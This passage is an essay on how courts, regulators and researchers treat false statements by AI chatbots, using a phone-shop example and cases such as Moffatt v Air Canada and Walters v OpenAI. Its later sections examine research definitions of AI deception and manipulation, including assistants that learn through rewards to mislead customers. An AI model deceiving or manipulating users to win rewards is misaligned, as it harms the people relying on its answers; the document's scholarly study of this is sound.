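American law is more generous to the buyer on this point. The *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American case law, includes a rule for sales under which even an innocent seller owes the buyer the difference between the price and the value of what the buyer received. The firm would be entitled to £600 in version C, at least in states that follow the rule. The two systems are closer on negligence. The Privy Council noted that the Restatement had imposed a duty of care on people whose business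 includes supplying information for others' transactions, and that later drafts extended it to speakers with a financial interest in the deal, which a shop selling phones clearly has.

### "Without belief in its truth"

If the speaker is an assistant with no beliefs, everything it tells a customer fits both Lord Herschell's phrase "without belief in its truth" and Carson's belief condition for deceiving. Read literally, *Derry v Peek* would make all its false answers fraudulent, even in version C, where it repeats the shop's own record and a human who did the same would be innocent. Modern lawyers still use similar words. Pert, in *Deceit, awareness and the Ivanishvili decision*, lists the defendant's lack of belief among the things a claimant must prove.

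The defence in section 2(1) would not help the assistant either, because it requires both reasonable grounds and actual belief. Even if the shop proved that it checked its records every week and that the manufacturer had made the error, the defence would fail because the assistant had believed nothing.

This result would make businesses guarantee whatever their assistants tell customers. There is a case for such a guarantee, because a shop can check its products more easily than its customers can, but it would be strange to create one by finding a machine dishonest. The House of Lords rejected a similar idea in 1889. A Court of Appeal judge had referred to investors' right to have only true statements made to them, and Lord Bramwell thought such a right would be "disastrous".

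### Whose honesty matters

Courts can avoid the literal result by looking for the legal person who made the statement. In July 2026, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of legal experts that explains how English law applies to new technology, published a statement on harm caused by AI. *The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026), from the barristers' chambers 4 Pump Court, notes that few such cases had reached the courts by then. Enyo Law's *Liability in the age of AI* summarises the Taskforce's view that AI isn't a legal person, and that liability for a false statement depends on attributing it to a legal person. According to Freshfields, another law firm, attribution is more likely when a business presents a chatbot as speaking on its behalf, as the shop does. A Canadian tribunal had already held an airline responsible for its chatbot's answer in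 *Moffatt v Air Canada*.

The wording of the 1967 Act supports this approach. Section 2(1) concerns a misrepresentation by "another party" to the contract, and the firm's contract is with the shop, so the shop must prove its belief.

However, this may only move the problem from the assistant to the shop. In version B, perhaps nobody at the shop has thought about whether this phone supports 5G. If the assistant's answer counts as the shop's statement, the shop made it without belief in its truth, and a literal reader could call the shop fraudulent.

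Lord Herschell counted a lack of belief as fraud because the speaker knowingly claims a belief he doesn't have, and he required the deception to be "wilful". Nobody at the shop made any such claim about the phone. A court also can't create dishonesty by combining one person's knowledge with another's words. In *Armstrong v Strain* (1952), the owner of a bungalow knew about its defects, and an estate agent who didn't know about them recommended it to a buyer. The Court of Appeal found no fraud because neither of them had been dishonest. The same reasoning protects the shop in version A if an employee typed "no 5G" into the record with no idea that the assistant would say "yes".

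The shop would lose this protection if its managers knew that the assistant said "yes" regardless of the record and left it running because it sold phones. They would be in much the same position as a salesperson who avoids opening the record. A court could find fraud from what the managers knew, without deciding anything about the assistant's mind.

Deceit also requires the speaker to intend the listener to act on the statement. If an assistant has no beliefs, it probably has no such intention. The Taskforce concluded that deceit could arise only if a developer or user intended the AI to produce the statement and someone to believe it. The intention requirement rules out deceit by the assistant more clearly than deceit by the shop, which put the assistant on its website so that customers would act on its answers. The directors in *Derry v Peek* also wanted investors to act on their prospectus,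 but they escaped liability because they were honest.

Honesty isn't enough for the defence in section 2(1), so a court would still have to decide what the shop believed. The product record seems to be the best evidence of that. The table shows what the firm could recover if a court used the record as evidence, excluding the cost of the phone cases.

| Product record | Human salesperson | Assistant, on the literal reading | Shop, if its record shows its belief |
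|---|---|---|---|
| No 5G (A) | Fraud: £600 | Fraud: £600 | No defence under section 2(1): £600 |
| Blank (B) | Fraud or negligence, depending on his state of mind: £600 | Fraud: £600 | No defence under section 2(1): £600 |
| Wrongly says yes (C) | Innocent if the record was reasonable to trust: rescission, or damages if the court prefers | Fraud: £600 | Innocent if the record was reasonable to trust: rescission, or damages if the court prefers |

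If the shop is treated as the speaker, it has to pay in versions A and B without anyone being called a fraud, and version C can still count as an honest mistake. But this may stretch the word "believe". Many shops import product data automatically from their suppliers, and perhaps no employee ever read the entry. A strict court could hold that nobody believed it and refuse the defence. A more flexible court could say that a business believes the information it relies on to price, describe and sell its goods, much as functionalists identify a person's beliefs by the role they play.

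If the firm only wants its money back, it can rescind the contract by showing that the shop's answer was false and led it to buy. It can return the phones and recover £2,000 in all three versions, whether or not the assistant has beliefs and however carefully the shop tested it. Courts granted rescission for innocent misrepresentations long before machines could make them. But rescission only undoes contracts, so it can't help a patient who takes the wrong dose of a medicine on a chatbot's advice.

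The judge in *Redgrave v Hurd*, Sir George Jessel, gave a second reason for rescission, which applies well to the shop. He thought that even a seller who made a false statement innocently is wrong to insist on keeping the bargain after learning the truth. When the firm complains, someone at the shop will look up the phone and find that it doesn't support 5G. That person will then have to decide whether the shop should keep the £2,000, knowing that the answer was false.

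## How law treats false statements made by machines

### A chatbot and a bereavement fare

In February 2023, a passenger named Jake Moffatt showed Air Canada that the chatbot on its website had given wrong advice about refunds. An employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline kept the money. Moffatt took the dispute to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. Its decision, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), became a standard reference on false statements by chatbots.

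Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022. Before booking flights between Vancouver and Toronto, Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. It answered that people who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The answer linked to another page of the website, which correctly stated that the airline would not consider requests made after travel.

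The airline argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but gave no reason. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". Rivers held that the chatbot was just part of the website and that the airline was responsible for everything on it. The airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and Moffatt had no reason to trust one part of the site more than another. The tribunal awarded Moffatt $650.88 for negligent misrepresentation, plus interest and fees. The $650.88 was the difference between the $1,630.36 Moffatt had paid for the flights and the $979.48 they would have cost at the reduced fare.

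This is close to version A of the phone case, because the business had the right information but its software gave the customer the opposite information. Rivers didn't need to decide whether the chatbot believed anything. He didn't name a careless employee, and he had no evidence of how the airline had tested the chatbot. He seems to have inferred the lack of care from the error and the airline's failure to explain it. That is reasonable when two parts of a website conflict, but it would be harder to justify in version C, where the shop's only fault is trusting a record that is normally right.

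The ruling has little authority. Business Law Today notes that it isn't a court decision. In an email to other legal scholars five days after the ruling, titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, Hedley (2024) called it a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis. The tribunal settles small disputes quickly and informally, and it decided this one from documents, without a hearing. Moffatt had no lawyer, and an employee represented the airline. The airline relied on its contract terms but didn't produce them, so a company that does produce its terms might do better.

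Nobody told the tribunal in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* whether the chatbot was a language model or a script with fixed answers, so the ruling can't establish a rule about AI. Sookman (2024) describes it as an incremental step from earlier law, which made businesses liable for their pre-programmed tools. The ruling is good evidence that an adjudicator will not easily let a company deny responsibility for its own website.

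A legislature could make an AI system a separate legal entity, as legislatures have done with companies. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, raised this possibility in its July 2025 discussion paper *AI and the law* but didn't recommend it. Separate legal status for the chatbot would have left Moffatt worse off unless the chatbot also had money or insurance, because the airline could have redirected his claim to a defendant that couldn't pay.

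### The programmer's knowledge

Many legal rules, unlike negligence, depend on what someone knew. In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), the Singapore Court of Appeal had to decide what one party to a contract knew when software had made the contract on its own.

In April 2017 a fault left Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange with hardly any current prices, and software run by a trading company, B2C2, sold ether there for about 10 bitcoin per ether, roughly 250 times the market rate. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued. Quoine relied on the doctrine of unilateral mistake, under which a contract can fail if one party makes a fundamental mistake and the other knows about it. But no human at B2C2 knew about the trades while they were happening.

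A majority of four judges upheld the ruling against Quoine, as Fountain Court's *Major judgment in cryptocurrency case handed down by Singapore Court of Appeal* (2020) reports. According to WongPartnership's *Singapore Court of Appeal Clarifies Application of Unilateral Mistake in Algorithmic Trading*, they asked whether the programmer who wrote B2C2's software knew, or ought to have known, that only someone making a mistake would accept its offer, and whether he had acted to take advantage of that. The programmer had chosen 10 bitcoin as a fallback price for times when the software had too little market data, and the majority did not find that he had chosen it to exploit such a mistake.

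The majority's approach makes sense for a deterministic program, which always gives the same output for the same input and so does what its programmer decided. It is harder to apply to the shop's assistant, because nobody wrote a rule telling it to say "yes" when the record is blank. A court that examined what the developer knew about the phone could find that the developer knew nothing about it.

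Part of the decision is still useful for language models. The trial court had considered only what the programmer knew when he wrote the software, but the Court of Appeal also considered what he knew up to the time of the contract. By the same reasoning, if the shop learns in June that its assistant invents answers about 5G and leaves it running, it can't rely on its earlier ignorance for a contract made in July.

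The fifth judge, Jonathan Mance, dissented. He would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on seeing the trades, and he believed such a trader would have recognised a serious mistake at once. His test is easier to apply to a language model, because a court can answer it without finding a person who knew of the mistake. A reasonable salesperson who saw a blank record next to the assistant's "yes" would notice that the answer had no basis.

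### False accusations in the United States

The defendant's state of mind matters most in American defamation cases, where people sue over false statements that damage their reputations. A private person must usually show at least that the defendant was negligent. A public figure must prove *actual malice*, which means that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was, not that the defendant acted out of spite.

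The journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving a gun-rights organisation. ChatGPT's reply included a made-up accusation that Mark Walters, a radio host, had embezzled the organisation's money. Walters sued for defamation, and in May 2025 a Georgia court ruled against him on three separate grounds in *Walters v OpenAI*. *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* (Goldman, 2025) quotes the main passages of the ruling.

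The court held that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position wouldn't have taken the answer as fact. Riehl had seen OpenAI's warnings, knew that ChatGPT sometimes made things up, and worked out within 90 minutes that this answer was made up. Walters also admitted that he had suffered no actual damage, and he couldn't prove that OpenAI was at fault under either a negligence or an actual malice standard.

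Walters argued that OpenAI was negligent because it released ChatGPT knowing that it would make false statements. The court replied that this would make a developer liable for every error "no matter the care it took". Walters needed evidence of what a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position would have done, and he offered none. On actual malice, he didn't challenge an expert's testimony that OpenAI had gone to great lengths to reduce such errors.

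This part of the ruling distinguishes knowing that a system makes mistakes from knowing that a particular statement is mistaken. The distinction is sound, since newspaper editors know that their papers will print some errors this year without knowing which statements will be wrong. But Goldman points out that judging negligence by industry practice may favor the market leader, because OpenAI largely sets that practice. And if general warnings were always enough to avoid liability, no plaintiff could win a case of this kind.

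Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, doubts that warnings will continue to carry as much weight as they do now, because people who rely on AI every day may believe its answers despite them. Walters might have lost in England too, but for a different reason. The Defamation Act 2013 requires a claimant to show serious harm to reputation, which is difficult when the only person who read the statement didn't believe it.

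Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, has a better claim to have suffered harm. Google's AI Overview, the summary that appears above its search results, falsely stated that the state's attorney general had sued the company over deceptive sales practices. The company alleges that former customers cancelled contracts after reading about the supposed lawsuit, according to PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims*. It is seeking more than $100 million, according to the law firm Quinn Emanuel. So far, the dispute in court has mainly been about where the case should be heard. In January 2026 a federal judge sent it back to a state court because Google had missed a deadline, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026). If the state court treats Wolf River as a private plaintiff,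 the company may only have to prove that Google was negligent.

In *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026), the activist Robby Starbuck alleges that Google's AI tools made 22 false statements about him between August and October 2025, many of them accusing him of serious crimes. He accepts, at least for now, that he is a public figure and must prove actual malice. On 24 July 2026, a Delaware Superior Court judge refused to dismiss his claim but did not find Google liable. At this stage, a Delaware court assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true and asks only whether he could possibly win.

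When the defendant is an organisation, the plaintiff must show that the people responsible for the publication had the required state of mind. Starbuck offers two kinds of evidence that someone at Google had it. One is that Google's AI told him it had a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people whose politics Google's executives disliked. Calvert (2026), in *Defamation by AI Hallucination*, calls this theory "sensational", as the judge had. Google objected that Starbuck can't accuse its AI of habitually making things up and then rely on what it says about itself. The judge thought the AI might have understood its own design and described it accurately, and deferred the question until the parties have exchanged evidence.

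Google's objection seems right to me as a matter of evidence, whatever the rules on dismissal require. A model that invents a criminal record can just as easily invent a confession, particularly when the person questioning it is looking for one.

The other evidence is Starbuck's complaints. He had complained publicly since 2023, and he wrote to Google's legal department twice before the 22 statements appeared. If those letters identified the false claims, and people who could have stopped the claims read the letters and did nothing, a jury could find that those people knew the claims were false, without deciding anything about the AI's mind. Walters had no such evidence, because nobody at OpenAI had any way of knowing what ChatGPT would tell Riehl. But the judge hadn't seen Starbuck's letters, and Starbuck still has to prove what they said and who read them.

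### An order to stop

Two German publishing companies obtained a remedy against Google over false statements without proving that anyone knew they were false. In January 2026, a search for one company's name with the German word for "scam" produced an AI Overview that began with "Yes", described the company's supposed tricks and advised victims what to do. It also linked the publishers to unrelated businesses.

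On 28 May 2026 a regional court in Munich, LG München I (2026), ordered Google to stop repeating most of these claims. Vetrugno (2026) explains in *A German Ruling on AI Overviews* that German law distinguishes a direct "interferer" from an indirect one. Courts have long treated search engines as indirect interferers, which have to act only after someone tells them about an obvious violation. The Munich court treated Google as a direct interferer because the overview was a new statement rather than a list of other people's pages. None of the pages the overview cited connected the publishers with the other businesses. The court attributed the statement to Google because Google had introduced the AI and only Google could influence its algorithms.

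A direct interferer can be liable without being at fault. LG München I also applied the rule that a statement means what a reasonable audience would understand by it, whatever the speaker intended. Google argued that readers could check the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The judges answered that people are normally liable for a false statement even if further research would expose it, and that an overview would be of little use if readers had to check every source.

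Like rescission for an innocent misrepresentation, the order ends something without making the defendant pay for past losses. Google would face a fine of up to €250,000 only if it broke the order. PPC Land's *Munich court holds Google liable for AI Overviews defamation* reports that a similar overview still appeared on 10 February, eight days after the publishers complained, so Google might have struggled to avoid liability even under a rule that required notice.

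The ruling is preliminary, and Connor reports for the broadcaster Deutsche Welle that Google said it would appeal. A court in Berlin took a different view four days later. According to the law firm Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), the Berlin judges thought that users understand an overview as a summary of other websites, for which the search company merely supplies the technology. Their case concerned trademarks and unfair competition, so the two decisions don't directly conflict. But the Berlin description doesn't fit the Munich facts very well, because the Munich overview contained an accusation found in none of its sources. If Google weren't responsible for that accusation, the publishers would have nobody to sue.

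### Risky agents without intentions

American courts can't easily follow the Munich ruling because the Constitution requires fault in many defamation cases. Ayres and Balkin propose looking for that fault in the system's design.

Their proposal has two parts. Courts could presume that a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of what it does. Where a rule requires purpose, knowledge or recklessness from a human, courts could instead ask whether the people who designed, maintained and used the program acted reasonably. Stricter duties would stay as they are, so a company that used AI to manage clients' money, for example, would owe them the same high standard of care as a human manager. The general principle is that nobody should be able to reduce their duty of care by replacing a human agent with a program.

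The presumption about intention isn't enough to establish deceit. If an assistant says "yes" to everyone, some customers will foreseeably believe something false, and a court could presume that the assistant intends this. But deceit traditionally also requires the speaker to believe that the statement is false, and presuming intent doesn't show that the assistant has this belief. The standard of reasonable care avoids the problem because it applies to people and companies.

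Ayres and Balkin compare a language model that makes false accusations to a badly designed product. We expect a journalist to investigate before publishing, but a model generates text in response to a prompt, so its designers have to take precautions in advance. They should choose training material carefully, test the model, filter out harmful answers and correct problems. They should also warn users, although a warning wouldn't excuse a careless design. The Georgia court gave OpenAI's warnings much more weight than Ayres and Balkin would.

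Several companies may share these duties. One may build the base model, another adjust it and a third offer it to the public, and each would be responsible for its own part. In the phone case, the developer would be responsible for the training and the shop for the lack of testing.

The proposal is weakest on free speech. American law makes public figures who sue for defamation prove actual malice because people who feared being sued over every careless mistake would say less about politics. Ayres and Balkin answer that a program has no liberty to protect and can't be frightened into silence. They are right about the program, but the company that would pay the damages can be frightened. It might stop its model from answering any questions about politicians, including a voter's question about a senator's real conviction. The company would also owe damages for a careless mistake about the senator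 that a newspaper could make without owing anything.

They anticipate part of this objection, replying that listeners also have a right to receive information, but courts don't protect deliberate libel just because somebody might like to read it. That reply works for deliberate libel but not for careless mistakes about public figures, which the actual-malice rule protects partly for readers' benefit. A more convincing defence is that a negligence standard requires only reasonable precautions, so a developer that had taken them could let its model discuss the senator. Whether developers would feel safe enough to do so would depend on how predictable the courts were.

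None of this helps the phone shop much, because it can't plausibly claim that having to check which phones support 5G would harm political debate.

Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, are less willing to give up on intention. They cite experiments in which AI agents persisted with goals and developed strategies of their own, and they propose factors for deciding when a court should treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for the purposes of a particular rule, without making the system a legal person. Under their approach, a court could treat an assistant that repeatedly steered customers away from the manufacturer's specifications differently from one that answered "yes" when it lacked the information. But the court would probably need records of many conversations to tell the two apart, and a customer normally has a record of only one.

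### Consumer protection

For decades, consumer protection agencies have been able to find statements deceptive without proving intent. Under the US Federal Trade Commission's 1983 policy statement on deception, a statement or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably in the circumstances and is *material*, meaning likely to affect what they choose or do. The Commission doesn't have to prove that the seller meant to mislead anyone, or that anyone actually was misled.

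The assistant's "yes" meets both conditions in all three versions of the phone case. A buyer can reasonably believe a shop about its own products, and one who asks about 5G presumably cares about the answer. So a shop that trusted a faulty record can engage in a deceptive practice, even though an honest salesperson who did the same wouldn't have deceived anyone under either the traditional definition or Carson's.

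Only the Commission can enforce the Federal Trade Commission Act, so the buyer can't sue under it, and the Commission is unlikely to pursue a single wrong answer. The seller's state of mind can also matter later. For instance, to obtain civil penalties for a breach of one of its rules, the Commission must show that the seller knew, or in the circumstances should have known, that the rule prohibited what it was doing.

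European law is similar. Under the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005, a practice is misleading if it contains false information or is likely to deceive the average consumer, and if it is also likely to lead that consumer to make a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made. The EU's Court of Justice has applied this to honest mistakes. In *UPC Magyarország* (2015), a Hungarian cable company told one customer the wrong end date for the period he had paid for. He relied on that date when he cancelled, and so paid two companies for the same few weeks. The court held that this was a misleading practice, even though the company hadn't meant to mislead him and nobody else was affected.

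*CHS Tour Services* (2013) is even closer to version C. A travel agency's brochure said that certain hotels were available only through the agency on certain dates. The hotels had promised this but broke their promise. The court held that the claim could be misleading even if the agency had done everything that professional care required. By the same reasoning, a shop that repeated a manufacturer's error about 5G would have misled a consumer. But the firm in the phone case couldn't rely on the directive, because it was buying phones for its business.

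These tests resemble the broad philosophical sense of "deceive", which covers accidents. A regulator has less reason to worry that the word sounds like an accusation, because it can order a shop to correct an answer without deciding whether anyone deserves blame. But the American and European tests are narrower than the philosophical sense, because a false belief counts only if an ordinary consumer might form it and act on it. A customer who misreads a clear "no" therefore has no complaint.

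### "Purposefully", or merely in effect

One prohibition in the EU's AI Act seems both to require intention and to do without it. Article 5(1)(a), as adopted in 2024, bans AI systems that use subliminal techniques or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". The techniques must have "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. They must also lead someone to make a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, in a way that causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

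The two phrases can be reconciled if "purposefully" describes the technique and "the objective, or the effect" describes what the technique does to people. Suppose a lender's designers build an assistant to play on customers' fear of missing out. They chose the technique on purpose, so it wouldn't matter if they never wanted anyone to take out an unaffordable loan. On this reading, the rule wouldn't apply to the lender if the assistant had learned the same technique in training without anyone noticing.

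In its February 2025 guidelines on prohibited practices, the European Commission reads the Article more broadly. It includes techniques that "objectively aim" to influence people in ways that undermine their autonomy, and notes that the Article refers to techniques used by the system, not by its provider. A system can therefore fall under the ban even if no human wanted it to manipulate anyone. The Commission mentions systems that learn manipulation from examples in their training data, or because manipulation gets good ratings during RLHF.

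This reading stops a company from avoiding the ban by letting software find the tricks. But it stretches the word "purposefully", which most readers would take to refer to somebody's purpose. The guidelines aren't binding, and the Court of Justice could prefer the narrower reading.

Recital 29, in the Act's preamble, says that the provider or user of a system need not have intended to cause significant harm. It doesn't say whether they must have intended to manipulate, so the Act can be read either way on that point. The recital also says that we can't presume an intention to distort behaviour when the distortion comes from outside factors that the provider or user couldn't control.

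The word order also makes it unclear whether "purposefully" applies to "deceptive" or only to "manipulative". If it applies only to "manipulative", a deceptive technique would need no purpose. The Commission's description of deceptive techniques is consistent with this reading, because it covers presenting false or misleading information with either the objective or the effect of deceiving people.

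On the Commission's reading, an assistant that had learned from customers' ratings to say "yes" whenever a record was blank might be using a deceptive technique. One that copied a single faulty record, as in version C, would hardly be using a technique. But a loss of £600 spread over ten phones probably isn't significant harm, so the ban is unlikely to cover the phone shop in any version. The ban would be more likely to cover a lender whose assistant had learned to say "yes" when customers asked if they could afford a loan.

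## Definitions of deception and manipulation written for AI systems

The AI Act leaves it unclear whether a system must have a purpose to count as manipulative. Researchers who write definitions for AI systems have to be more explicit, because the definitions must be usable on a machine. Some definitions keep versions of intention and belief, while others depend only on what happens to the listener.

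### Intention as a pattern of behaviour

Ward and co-authors (2023) stay closest to the human concept. They define deceiving, in a passage Tarsney quotes, as intentionally giving someone a false belief that the deceiver doesn't believe to be true. This is almost the same as Carson's broader definition, so a speaker with no view on a question can still deceive someone about it. Ward and co-authors add definitions of "intentionally" and "believe" based on how a system behaves. They state these within a *structural causal game*, a mathematical model of how agents' decisions and facts about the world affect one another and the agents' payoffs.

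In such a game, an agent believes a claim if it acts as it would after observing that the claim was true, and would act differently after observing that it was false. The firm believed that the phone supported 5G, because it ordered ten and would not have ordered them if it had seen proof that the phone lacked 5G. An assistant that says "yes" whatever it observes has no belief about 5G in this sense. It therefore meets the condition of not believing its answer, and whether it deceives the firm depends on its intention.

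The test of intention develops an idea from Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner. If an agent acts in order to bring something about, it loses that reason for acting once the result is guaranteed. We can apply the test to the shop's assistant in four steps:

1. Choose something else that the assistant could have said, such as "I don't know".
2. Work out the assistant's payoff for each answer.
3. Imagine that the customer will believe the phone supports 5G whichever answer the assistant gives, and work out the payoff for "I don't know" again.
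4. If "I don't know" now does at least as well as "yes" originally did, the assistant intended the customer to have that belief.

Suppose one assistant scores 10 points for every order, and customers order only if they think the phone supports 5G. An automatic grader gives a second assistant 10 points for any answer that begins with "yes", whatever the customer thinks or does.

| What earns points | "Yes" | "I don't know" | "I don't know", with the belief guaranteed | Intends the belief? |
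|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orders | 10 | 0 | 10 | Yes |
| Saying "yes" | 10 | 0 | 0 | No |

The first assistant says "yes" only because of the effect on what the customer believes. For the second, the customer's belief is a side effect. Only the first deceives the customer, although both give the same answer and both cost the customer £600. This is a sensible account of intention, but it separates two cases that look identical to the customer. RLHF probably involves both, since a rater may prefer an answer because it misled them or simply because it sounds confident.

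The test also requires payoffs. These are easy to find in an invented game, but a language model receives none from customers after its training ends, so a tester has to infer what it is pursuing. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, point out that such tests are hard to apply without access to a system's goals and its model of the world, which in a language model is often only implicit. The same difficulty affects Hal Ashton's definitions of intent, which draw on criminal law. In the most basic one, a system intends a result if it had alternatives, could observe the result, foresaw that its action would cause it, and benefited from it. A tester may be able to tell from a chat log that the customer believed the assistant, but not what the assistant foresaw.

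### Acting as if

Carroll and colleagues are interested in systems that manipulate people without their designers wanting them to. They set out four features that a definition of manipulation might include, but don't settle on a single definition.

The first is an *incentive*, which a system has for any behaviour that increases its reward in training. If a video site rewards its recommendation software for keeping people watching, the software has an incentive to steer them into a long series that they won't want to abandon after so many hours. The incentive exists even if the software never learns to do this, perhaps because it has too little data. A system has *intent* if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour will affect some objective. Carroll and colleagues stress that this implies nothing about whether the system has a mind or moral status. *Covertness*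 is the degree to which people are unaware of how the system is trying to change them, and *harm* is the damage it does to them.

Harm is hard to establish because people's tastes and opinions change anyway. A tester has to estimate how a viewer would have changed without the recommendations, and it isn't clear whether to assume the viewer would have seen random videos, used a competitor's site or gone for a walk instead.

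Tarsney quotes a definition from Carroll and colleagues that uses three of the four features. A system manipulates if it acts "as if it were pursuing an incentive" to change someone intentionally and covertly. The words "as if" are there to avoid claiming that the system really has intentions.

Tarsney argues that definitions based on what a system acts as if it wants bring back most of the difficulty of identifying its intentions. A system's behaviour may not fit any goal, yet still push people consistently in one direction. For example, an assistant might promise 5G to everyone but also lose sales by inventing delivery delays. It would be hard to say what the assistant was acting as if it wanted, but its customers would still end up with false beliefs about 5G.

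But a definition that leaves out intent and relies only on incentives, covertness and harm can count accidents as manipulation. Systems that learn by trial and error sometimes try actions at random. Carroll and colleagues imagine that one of these actions is covert, harmful and well rewarded. The action would meet this definition, even though the system may never repeat it.

An "as if" claim can also be tested by checking whether a system adapts its behaviour in ways that preserve its influence over people, as Carroll and colleagues suggest. A tester could simulate customers who distrust a quick "yes" and see whether the assistant finds another way to persuade them. If it keeps saying "yes" to customers who no longer believe it, it probably has a habit rather than a plan. The result is useful for designing safeguards, since a system that adapts may also find its way around them, but it is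 less useful to customers whom the habit has already misled.

Carroll and colleagues also think manipulation probably has to be covert. On their view, people who know they are being influenced have been persuaded if they accept it and coerced if they don't. Tarsney disagrees, because advertisements and political messages can manipulate people who recognise them as such. The shop's countdown clock supports Tarsney, because a customer may recognise it as a sales trick, resent it and still hurry, without being forced to buy anything.

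### Purpose and benefit

Park and colleagues call a system deceptive if it "systematically" gives others false beliefs "as a way of promoting" some outcome other than finding the truth. Their definition doesn't mention the speaker's beliefs, although they used CICERO to argue that AI systems can have beliefs.

The word "systematically" excludes isolated errors, such as repeating one faulty entry in a product record. The phrase "as a way of promoting" excludes false beliefs that don't benefit the system. For example, a model may regularly give the wrong date for a battle because the books it learned from were wrong, but it gains nothing when people believe that date.

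Tarsney thinks this phrase arguably attributes an intention to the system. Park and colleagues reply that we needn't take it literally. We do say that a plant turns its leaves to catch the light without meaning that it has a plan. However, the phrase gives much the same results as Ward and co-authors' test. On both definitions, the assistant that scores points for orders deceives customers, because their false beliefs lead to the orders, but the assistant that scores points just for saying "yes" does not, because it would get its points even if nobody believed it.

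Kenton and co-authors (2021) took their definition from the study of animals. A bird that gives the alarm call for a hawk when there is no hawk may scare its rivals away from food. Biologists can call this deception without knowing what the bird thinks. Kenton and co-authors slightly modified a definition by William Searcy and Stephen Nowicki, so that deception occurs when three conditions hold:

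1. A receiver registers something, *Y*, from a signaller. The signaller's silence can count.
2. The receiver's response benefits the signaller, and would be appropriate if *Y* meant that *X* was the case.
3. *X* is not the case.

In the phone example, *Y* is the assistant's "yes", *X* is that the phone supports 5G, and the response is the order. Since silence can count, the definition could also cover an assistant that recommends the phone to someone who needs 5G without mentioning that the phone doesn't support it.

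It isn't obvious what benefits a computer program. Kenton and co-authors suggest looking at the objective it was trained on, or inferring its objectives from how it behaves in situations unlike its training. Tarsney considers the training objective too narrow and thinks inferring objectives raises most of the usual problems of attributing preferences to machines.

The definition also counts some honest mistakes as deception. If an assistant trained to make sales repeats a faulty "yes" from the record, it benefits from the firm's order, so by this definition it has deceived the firm. Repeating a faulty "no" about a phone that does support 5G would lose it the sale and so wouldn't count as deception, although in both cases it did what a careful salesperson would have done. Referring to benefit makes more sense in biology, where natural selection can favour a false signal because it regularly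 helps the animal that gives it. Training can favour false answers in the same way, but one bad record doesn't show that it has. Adding Park and colleagues' word "systematically" to the definition would exclude isolated mistakes like this.

For manipulation, Kenton and co-authors again require that the human's response benefits the system. The response must also result from bypassed deliberation, a faulty mental state, or pressure from a penalty the system imposes for refusing. Philosophers have used these three kinds of influence to explain manipulation between people. Carroll and colleagues report that Kenton and co-authors recognised how broad this definition is, since it might include a story that plays on the reader's emotions. Tarsney adds that people may believe a very reliable source without deliberating. For example, a driver who follows a good navigation app without deliberating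 usually doesn't object to being influenced this way.

### What a system should have recognised

Evans and co-authors (2021) suggest holding AI systems to a standard of truthfulness instead. A system should avoid *negligent falsehoods*, which are statements that are "unacceptably likely to be false" and that contemporary AI systems should have been able to recognise as such. Jennifer Saul had used the same term for claims that people make without taking enough care. Evans and co-authors judge a statement by what AI systems of the time can recognise rather than by the speaker's care, so the standard rises as the technology improves.

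Applying the standard doesn't require finding out what the assistant believed or wanted. A "yes" that contradicts the record in front of the assistant clearly falls below the standard. Despite the standard's name, a "yes" that turns out to be true might also fall below it if the record was blank and the assistant was guessing.

Someone still has to decide what probability counts as "unacceptably likely". A 20% chance of error may be tolerable in casual conversation, but not when a firm is about to spend £2,000.

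Someone also has to decide which systems to compare the assistant with. A small shop may use a cheap model that misses errors the best models would catch, and it may be unable to afford an acceptable one if the best models set the standard. But if ordinary industry practice sets the standard, developers can keep it low by all being careless. It is also unclear whether "able to recognise" includes looking things up. In version C, the record gives the assistant no reason to doubt that the phone supports 5G, but an assistant that can browse the web might quickly find the manufacturer's specifications.

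Evans and co-authors propose institutions that would evaluate AI systems before and after release. They worry that political interests could capture these institutions and use them for censorship or propaganda. The risk is small for a question like whether a phone supports 5G, but much greater for a disputed claim about a war or an election, where evaluators may judge what a system should have recognised simply by their own opinion of the dispute.

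People might reasonably hold AI systems to a stricter standard than they hold each other. Evans and co-authors, quoted by Tarsney, give three reasons: AI systems could plausibly meet a higher standard consistently, their freedom to lie may matter less than a person's, and monitoring them could take far fewer resources.

The standard doesn't cover true statements that mislead. Tarsney's example is a politician who says that "some people may have to pay higher taxes" under a plan that will raise everyone's taxes. Evans and co-authors suggest that users protect themselves through *truthfulness amplification*, which means asking a further question, such as whether an impartial auditor would call the last answer misleading. An assistant that has to avoid negligent falsehoods in its reply can't easily go on misleading the user.

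The idea is clever, but Tarsney doubts that it is enough. People who read an advertisement or a campaign message usually can't question it, and users might trust a capable system so much that they never think of asking. A shop could address the second problem by automatically putting the auditor question to its assistant and showing customers the reply, but this wouldn't help someone who reads the assistant's words in an email.

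### What people would believe if they knew more

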